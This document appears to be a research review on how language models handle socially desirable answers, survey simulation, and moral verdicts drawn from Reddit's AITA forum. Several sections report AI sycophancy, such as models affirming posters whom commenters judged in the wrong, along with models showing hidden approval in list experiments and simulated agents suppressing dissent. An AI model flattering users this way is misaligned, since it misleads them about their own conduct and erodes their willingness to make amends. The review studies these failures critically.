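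Models also seem to describe the spread of opinion in a group better than they reproduce it by answering as its members, according to earlier work cited in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026).

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, had three models answer questions from a 2020 American election survey as 5,441 invented respondents, each with an age, race, party and other traits. For nine questions, they marked one end of the range of answers as socially desirable, such as more government spending to help people pay for health insurance. On average, all three models' answers were closer to that end than the real respondents' answers. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum), the average difference was 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.12 for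 Llama-3.1-70B.

The desirable answer was also the more left-wing one on all nine questions, so a model with left-leaning output would score much the same even if it had no general tendency towards respectable answers. The real respondents may also have made their answers more respectable because they were taking a survey. If so, the scores understate how far the models were from private opinion.

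Chapala and colleagues asked three models what "this respondent" would think, which makes the task more like a prediction. Two of the models moved closer to the real answers on average, but the improvement was small and may not carry over to other questions. Adding a preamble that promised nobody would judge the answers, a standard way to reassure people, moved GPT-4.1-mini further from the real answers.

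Simulated people can also be too consistent. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) used language models to simulate respondents to surveys about misinformation. The respondents' characteristics explained far more of the variation in the simulated answers than in the real ones, which the researchers attribute partly to how the training data represent misinformation. A model that infers someone's private beliefs from their other attitudes may therefore be too confident.

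Other experiments have found close parallels to human self-presentation. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, gave nine models a personality questionnaire twice, asking them first to answer honestly and then to make a good impression. The answers changed a great deal on ordinary rating scales, but much less when the models had to choose between statements that sounded equally good. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models agreed with a group more often when their names were on their ballots. This looks like an audience effect, although a model has no reputation among colleagues to protect. The models may have learned from text how people behave when others can identify them, or later training may have rewarded agreeable answers.

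### Looking for hidden approval

In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) ran list experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The basic list had two plainly true statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals", and two plainly false ones, such as "The Earth is flat". A longer list added a sensitive statement, such as "Torture can sometimes be justified". Chupilkin asked each model 100 times per list how many of the statements it agreed with.

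Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 all reported agreeing with more statements on a list when Chupilkin added one saying that mass surveillance can sometimes be justified. Claude's and Gemini's counts also rose for similar statements about torture, discrimination and a first nuclear strike. When Chupilkin asked for a direct yes or no, Claude rejected all four statements, and Gemini and GPT-5 accepted only the one about surveillance. Adding "The Sun rises in the West" had no effect, so the length of the list doesn't explain the results.

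This resembles preference falsification, but the lists did not conceal the models' answers. A model that answers basic science questions correctly will agree with exactly two of the first four statements, so a count of three shows that it also agreed with the fifth. When researchers make lists for people, they choose statements that avoid this problem. Perhaps training has taught these models to avoid approving of torture in words, and a request for only a number is too different from the training examples to prompt the same caution.

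Chupilkin warns against treating the results as models' "true beliefs". *Mind the Gap* (2026) finds that the difference between models' stated and revealed preferences depends on how researchers elicit those preferences, which is another reason for caution. Even if a model had hidden approvals, they would not be evidence of what the writers of its training text privately think.

### What later training adds

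Pretraining on web text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant, often by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. Social pressure can affect the model at this stage too, because someone paid to compare two answers may choose the one that a sensible person is supposed to prefer.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and the assistants built from them predicted 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. The assistants did better on single-round games, by about four to one, and on choices between lotteries, by about two to one.

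In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment training shifts a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of. This doesn't make the predictions less accurate in simple games, where people mostly do what theory recommends, but it does once players start to retaliate. The study measured what people did, so it bears most directly on empirical expectations. If the same shift affects moral questions, a base model might be the better guide to views that people hold but don't endorse in public, though the study did not test this.

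*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that training on human preferences can make a model's behaviour less human-like, even when people supplied all the responses and judgments. People do not always prefer the answer they would have given themselves, so this can happen without text written by machines or by unusual people.

Later training affects models differently. Borah and colleagues found that it made Llama more willing to put personal preference above custom, while Mistral and DeepSeek became more inclined to follow custom. It can also change what models express openly more than it changes their underlying associations. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes research in which models showed little prejudice when a prompt mentioned race, but much more when African American English only implied it. This was especially true of models trained on human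 feedback. They followed the norm against open prejudice, much as people do in company, while associations from the training text still affected their output in less obvious cases.

### Learning from what people do

If stated opinions are unreliable, developers could train models on behaviour instead. In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) made 50 million training examples from about 1.5 million advertisements on Facebook and Meta's other platforms. The data show how often people in each American state, age group and gender saw each advertisement, and the researchers adjusted for group size. They trained models on tasks such as predicting which group an advertisement would appeal to most and rewriting it for a different group.

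Groups with similar advertising data also tended to give similar answers in opinion surveys. The correlation was 0.87 across pairs of regions and 0.65 across pairs of age and gender groups. Training on the advertising data brought models closer to American public opinion on more than 14,000 survey questions. A mid-sized Llama model's score rose from 81.2 to 85.8 out of 100, and models of other sizes gained one to two points.

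Who sees an advertisement depends on the advertiser's targeting and Meta's delivery system as well as on people's interests, so the data are an indirect record of behaviour. The bigger problem is that Bhattacharyya and colleagues scored the models against survey answers. If the advertising data revealed that many people privately care less about something than they tell a pollster, a model that learned this would score lower. The results show that behaviour helps to predict stated opinion, but not whether it reveals anything that people hide.

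People's behaviour can also differ from their stated preferences without being a more accurate sign of what they prefer. In *PRISM-X* (2026), people compared several chatbots, and their behaviour matched their stated preference in only about 30% to 39% of cases. The study measured behaviour by which chatbot people spoke to first and how much they wrote to each, but a person may write more to a chatbot because it keeps misunderstanding her.

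People also follow norms they privately reject, so a model trained on payments into the office envelope could not distinguish payers who think they ought to contribute from those who don't.

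## Community verdicts as the correct answer for AI models

Researchers now use AITA verdicts to grade language models. They show a model a post, compare its verdict with the forum's (usually the label on the top-voted comment), and count a mismatch as an error. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses the verdicts to train models. Both uses make sense only if the forum's verdict is the answer a model should give, which depends partly on whether the verdict records performed norms or privately held ones.

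### How closely models match Reddit

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 posts from October 2022 to March 2023. Each model received the forum's definitions of its five labels, chose a label for each post and explained the choice in a paragraph.

| Source of the verdict | NTA | YTA |
|---|---|---|
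| Reddit's top comment | 76.4% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 12.7% |
| Claude Haiku | 86.9% | 8.3% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 88.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.8% | 14.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.3% | 31.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 79.2% |

Some models were more lenient than Reddit and others much harsher. GPT-4's verdict totals were close to Reddit's, but it often condemned different posts. Its agreement with Reddit, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.34, and no other model scored higher. When GPT-4 judged the same posts twice, alpha was 0.85, so randomness in its answers explains little of the mismatch.

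One poster refused to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for their 18-year-old sister, who had social anxiety. Reddit's top comment condemned the poster because the sister risked getting pregnant. Most of the models' explanations did not address that risk and focused on whether anxious people should face their fears. Claude Haiku's verdict was "not the asshole" (NTA). Some of the models' apparent leniency may therefore come from misunderstanding what matters in a post.

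The models did better as a group. When more of them agreed on NTA or YTA for a post, a larger share of commenters had chosen that label too.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, found that five newer models leaned more clearly towards leniency. They used 847 highly rated posts and left out contested cases. Reddit users had condemned the poster in 454 of the 847. They prompted each model to act as an impartial evaluator. By majority vote, the models acquitted 155 of 431 posters whom Reddit users had condemned (36.0%), but condemned only 38 of 382 whom Reddit users had acquitted (9.9%).

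Some models leaned towards acquitting posters much more than others. OpenAI's o4-mini matched Reddit's verdict on 50.9% of the posts where Reddit had condemned the poster and 89.3% of those where it had acquitted them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash matched it on about 74% of each. Translating the posts into Chinese made DeepSeek and Qwen much more lenient towards posters whom Reddit had condemned, but hardly affected Claude.

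### When commenters disagree

A single correct label hides how divided the commenters were. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, kept the full distribution of judgments, 51,776 in total on 1,618 dilemmas. They had a model rewrite each post to remove signs of its origin, and kept only the rewrites that the model no longer recognised as coming from AITA. They then asked each of ten models for as many judgments of each dilemma as Reddit users had given, and compared the share of the model's judgments that found the behaviour acceptable with the share of the users' judgments that did.

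The average difference between models and commenters was 25 percentage points for the best single models and 22 for a panel of several models. The models came close to the commenters when nearly all commenters agreed, but when commenters were almost evenly split, the gap grew to about 30 points for the panel and 34 for the GPT models. A 34-point gap means that when half of the commenters found something acceptable, a model typically gave one verdict, usually "acceptable", about 84% of the time.

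Part of this decline is arithmetic, because a model that always gave the majority's answer would miss by 5 points when 95% of commenters agreed and by 45 points when 55% did. So the result doesn't show that models understand hard cases less well. But someone who asks a model about a disputed case will usually get one side's answer, with no sign that people disagree.

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of those in the models' explanations and 35.2% of those in the commenters'. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' values and 5.5% of the commenters'. A model that gives autonomy this much weight might readily find people not at fault for refusing favours, including a woman who keeps her purse closed, even if it has no tendency to please the person asking for its verdict.

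### The same quarrel, asked about differently

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested whether a model gives the same verdict on a quarrel when the post describing it changes. They made small changes to 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025 and gave every version to four models.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant detail or a single sentence | 7.5% |
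| A remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view or the forum's style | 24.3% |
| The order of verdict and explanation in the answer | 22.8% |
| No instructions at all, only the post | 55.0% |

The models changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts when they judged the same text again, so the first row is mostly noise. The last row matters most for people who use chatbots. When the prompt asked for a verdict, the models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases. When they received only the post, they replied with advice, and a second model classified the verdict that the advice implied. By that classification, 9.2% of the replies blamed the narrator alone, and about a fifth gave no verdict.

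Russo and colleagues compared commenters who read the original posts with models given rewritten ones, so the rewriting may explain some of the gap they found.

### Measuring flattery with AITA

Sycophancy in a language model usually means agreeing with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. Social sycophancy is broader and means affirming the user excessively, including their actions and self-image. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured it using 2,000 posts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the 11 models tested affirmed the poster in 51% of these posts. The models could answer only YTA ("you're the asshole") or NTA ("not the asshole"), according to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

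The human figure for comparison is 0% only because the researchers chose posts with a YTA verdict. Many individual commenters would fail the same test. On the posts that Chen and colleagues chose for being divisive, about a third of commenters disagreed with the majority.

A model might also judge these posters not at fault because its norms differ from Reddit's. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tried to rule this out with 1,591 pairs of posts, each made up of an original that Reddit had judged NTA and a version that GPT-4o had written from the other person's side. A model with unusual but consistent norms should favour the same person in both versions. On average, the models told both narrators that they were not at fault in 48% of pairs. The rate ranged from 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash to 68% for Llama 3 8B.

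This is good evidence that the models do not apply consistent norms to these conflicts, but it doesn't prove flattery. A model that ignored the posts and answered NTA 70% of the time would give both parties NTA in 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7). *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) reports that base models give almost the same label whatever the post contains. People might also judge both narrators NTA, since each account leaves out what the other person would have mentioned.

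Other measures of social sycophancy score a reply's wording, such as whether it validates the user's feelings. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, had a model reword Reddit's top YTA comments to acknowledge the poster's perspective. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the reworded comments scored much higher for sycophancy, so these measures partly penalise tact.

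In an experiment, 200 participants rated the tactful versions of human comments 1.5 points higher than the blunt ones on a seven-point scale. The preference held even among those who thought the poster was wrong. Reddit's voters had put the blunt versions at the top, perhaps because blunt comments are more fun to read. The tone of an AITA comment may therefore be partly a performance even when its verdict is sincere.

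### Why models might be more lenient

Models might flatter the person asking. Or people might judge more harshly on Reddit than they do in private, in which case the models could be closer to private opinion. Or replying to the poster might be different from giving a verdict before a crowd. A friend may say "I see why you did it" about something she would call wrong if a third person asked.

A simpler possibility is that the models default to NTA. Most AITA posts get that verdict, so a model that has learned the forum's patterns should choose it when the verdict is unclear. If a post contains a detail that is three times as common in condemned posts as in acquitted ones, the chance that Reddit condemned the poster is about 40% at the rates in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's data, and NTA is the better guess. In Li and colleagues' sample, where more than half of the posters were condemned, the chance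 is about 78%, so a model that still guessed NTA would look lenient.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for a typical poster whom Reddit condemned and a chatbot consoled.

| Explanation | The other person in the quarrel asks the model, "Was she wrong?" | The poster asks the model for a one-word verdict | People judge the post in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models flatter the user | Yes | NTA | YTA |
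| Reddit is harsher in public | No | NTA | NTA |
| A reply is a different act | Yes | YTA | YTA |
| Models have a habit of acquitting | No | NTA | YTA |

Blame fell from 38.2% to 9.2% while Reddit's verdicts on the posts stayed the same, so Reddit's harshness can't explain the fall. This suggests that much of the leniency in ordinary conversations comes from the kind of reply a model gives. But the models in the studies by Cheng and Li and their colleagues had to give a verdict and were still lenient, so the difference between advice and verdicts is not the whole explanation.

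Private judgments give little support to the idea that Reddit is unusually harsh. Cheng and colleagues report that their findings hold when online crowdworkers' judgments replace Reddit's, although the workers may have had their own reasons to give a respectable answer. Chen and colleagues' participants also answered privately, and matched the forum's majority somewhat less often than commenters did. Their match rate doesn't separate harsher judgments from more lenient ones, so Reddit could be a little harsher than private opinion, but probably not by as much as 51%.

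The evidence for flattery is mixed. Cheng and colleagues looked at datasets in which people chose between two replies to a request for advice, and found that 38% of the preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. Training on such data would reward flattery slightly. But when they rewrote the paired posts in the third person, so that there was no narrator to flatter, the share of double acquittals fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and did not fall for Llama 70B. A general habit of acquitting people would explain that result better than flattery would.

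Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found that adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" made models slightly more likely to blame the narrator, whereas simple flattery would have made them less likely to. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea even though caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models initially blamed nobody, but blamed him when that sentence replaced his closing question.

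*Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests another source for the consoling style. After SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on example conversations, 62% of its replies to condemned posters validated their feelings. After later training on preferences, 52% did. The model seems to have picked up the style mainly by imitating how assistants reply, which fits the view that replying to someone is a different act from giving a verdict. These percentages measure wording, though, and a reply that validates a poster's feelings can still say that the poster was wrong.

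The question in the table's second column would best separate flattery from habit, because there the user is accusing someone else. In the flipped pairs, both narrators ask about their own conduct.

### When an expected norm is the right answer

Critics and defenders of Cheng and colleagues' study both accept that the choice of human comparison matters. In a letter to the journal *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Meng questioned the study's method and interpretation. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues say the right comparison depends on the role people expect an AI system to play. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because users often see AI as a neutral outsider. They leave open whether the gap between AI and human judgments would be larger or smaller with close friends, who might judge differently.

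For etiquette, the expected norm is usually the right target. A visitor who asks how much to tip wants to know what waiters and other diners expect, not whether they privately think tipping is a good custom. The same is true when someone wants to predict a reaction, as when the woman in the office asks whether her colleagues will mind. But she needs to know what her own colleagues expect, and AITA's majority comes from mostly young strangers who have read one side of the story. A model that predicts that majority perfectly could still be wrong about her office.

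Other people's expectations are only part of the answer when someone asks what to do. Suppose a husband in Riyadh had asked a chatbot in 2018 whether his wife should take a job. A model that repeated what men there expected of one another would have discouraged him, although most of the men Bursztyn and colleagues asked in private supported women working. A good adviser would mention that some neighbours might disapprove, and discuss what the couple want and whether disapproval is as common as the husband thinks.

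Verdicts can also become outdated as views change. A model trained on old threads would repeat the expectations of the people who wrote them, and people may still expect others to disapprove of something after most have stopped disapproving of it themselves. Grading the model against the same threads would reward outdated answers.

For disputed cases, a model could report the split instead of choosing a side. This is more honest, but it can still sway users. People who learn that they are in the minority may lose confidence without hearing any argument, as some of Chen and colleagues' participants did. A split on AITA also reflects who chose to comment, so a model that presented it as what "people think" could persuade users to give up a view that most people share.

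The best argument for using AITA verdicts anyway is that unearned approval does harm. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past, and instructed the chatbot to treat each person's actions as either justified or unjustified. Those who got the approving version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's replies higher.

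This shows that a chatbot's verdict affects people, but not which verdict is correct. Both versions took a fixed side regardless of what had happened, and there was no neutral version for comparison. A chatbot that wrongly condemns people could push them to apologise for things they had a right to do. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* does count errors in both directions, but a model that made no errors by this standard would still have learned to reproduce the forum's labels, including those that partly result from a lucky early comment.

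AITA verdicts are more useful for flagging a model's possible mistakes than for defining the correct answer. If a model finds no fault with a poster whom nearly all commenters condemned, and whom people judging privately also condemn, it has probably missed something. But disagreement with a 60% majority is, by itself, only weak evidence that the model is wrong.

### Repeating a norm that few people hold

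A chatbot that repeats an expected norm could help sustain a mistaken belief. If all 100 people in the invented office ask a chatbot trained on the staff meeting whether most of their colleagues object to not chipping in, it will say yes, although only 30 privately object. Each person may take this answer as independent evidence, but it only repeats what they have already heard from one another. What they say next may become training text for a later model. Coggins and Steinert described this loop for robots.

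YS simulated a related process among AI agents. In each of 100 scenarios, 20 agents running on the same model discussed a policy, such as a full return to the office. The prompts gave 16 agents a private belief against the policy and four a belief in favour. The 16 opponents' prompts also described apparent support for the policy and told them to fit in.

Across eight models, 64% to 94% of the dissenters did not oppose the policy in the discussion. Without the description of support and the instruction to fit in, the figure was still 52% to 92%. When YS privately asked agents from three of the models how many in the group opposed the policy, the average estimates were 66%, 49% and 42%, while the true figure was 80%. On average, the agents underestimated the opposition after a discussion in which most dissenters held back, much as people misjudge the group in Miller's example of the silent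 lecture hall.

YS then had one speaker object openly. This caused a large rise in open opposition in 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o, but in at most 26% for each of the other seven models. When the speaker instead announced that an anonymous poll had found 80% opposed, GPT-4o's figure fell to 25%. Kimi-K2.7's stayed at zero whatever the speaker said. In Riyadh, by contrast, learning the true figure led some men to act differently.

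The simulation is limited as evidence about either models or people. The agents' beliefs came from a prompt, so the "private" view was one instruction among several, and the scenarios were written so that dissent had bad consequences. YS scored statements by keywords and counted neutral ones as conformity, so an agent that avoided the subject was counted the same as one that praised the policy. The study had no matching groups of people for comparison. The agents also talked only to one another, so the study cannot show whether a chatbot changes what its users believe about their neighbours.

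One reason not to use groups of simulated people to find out what a real community privately thinks is that their discussions can hide even the beliefs the researcher gave them. A chatbot could work against pluralistic ignorance by telling users what anonymous surveys have found. Such surveys exist for women's work and climate policy, but not for most of the quarrels on AITA.
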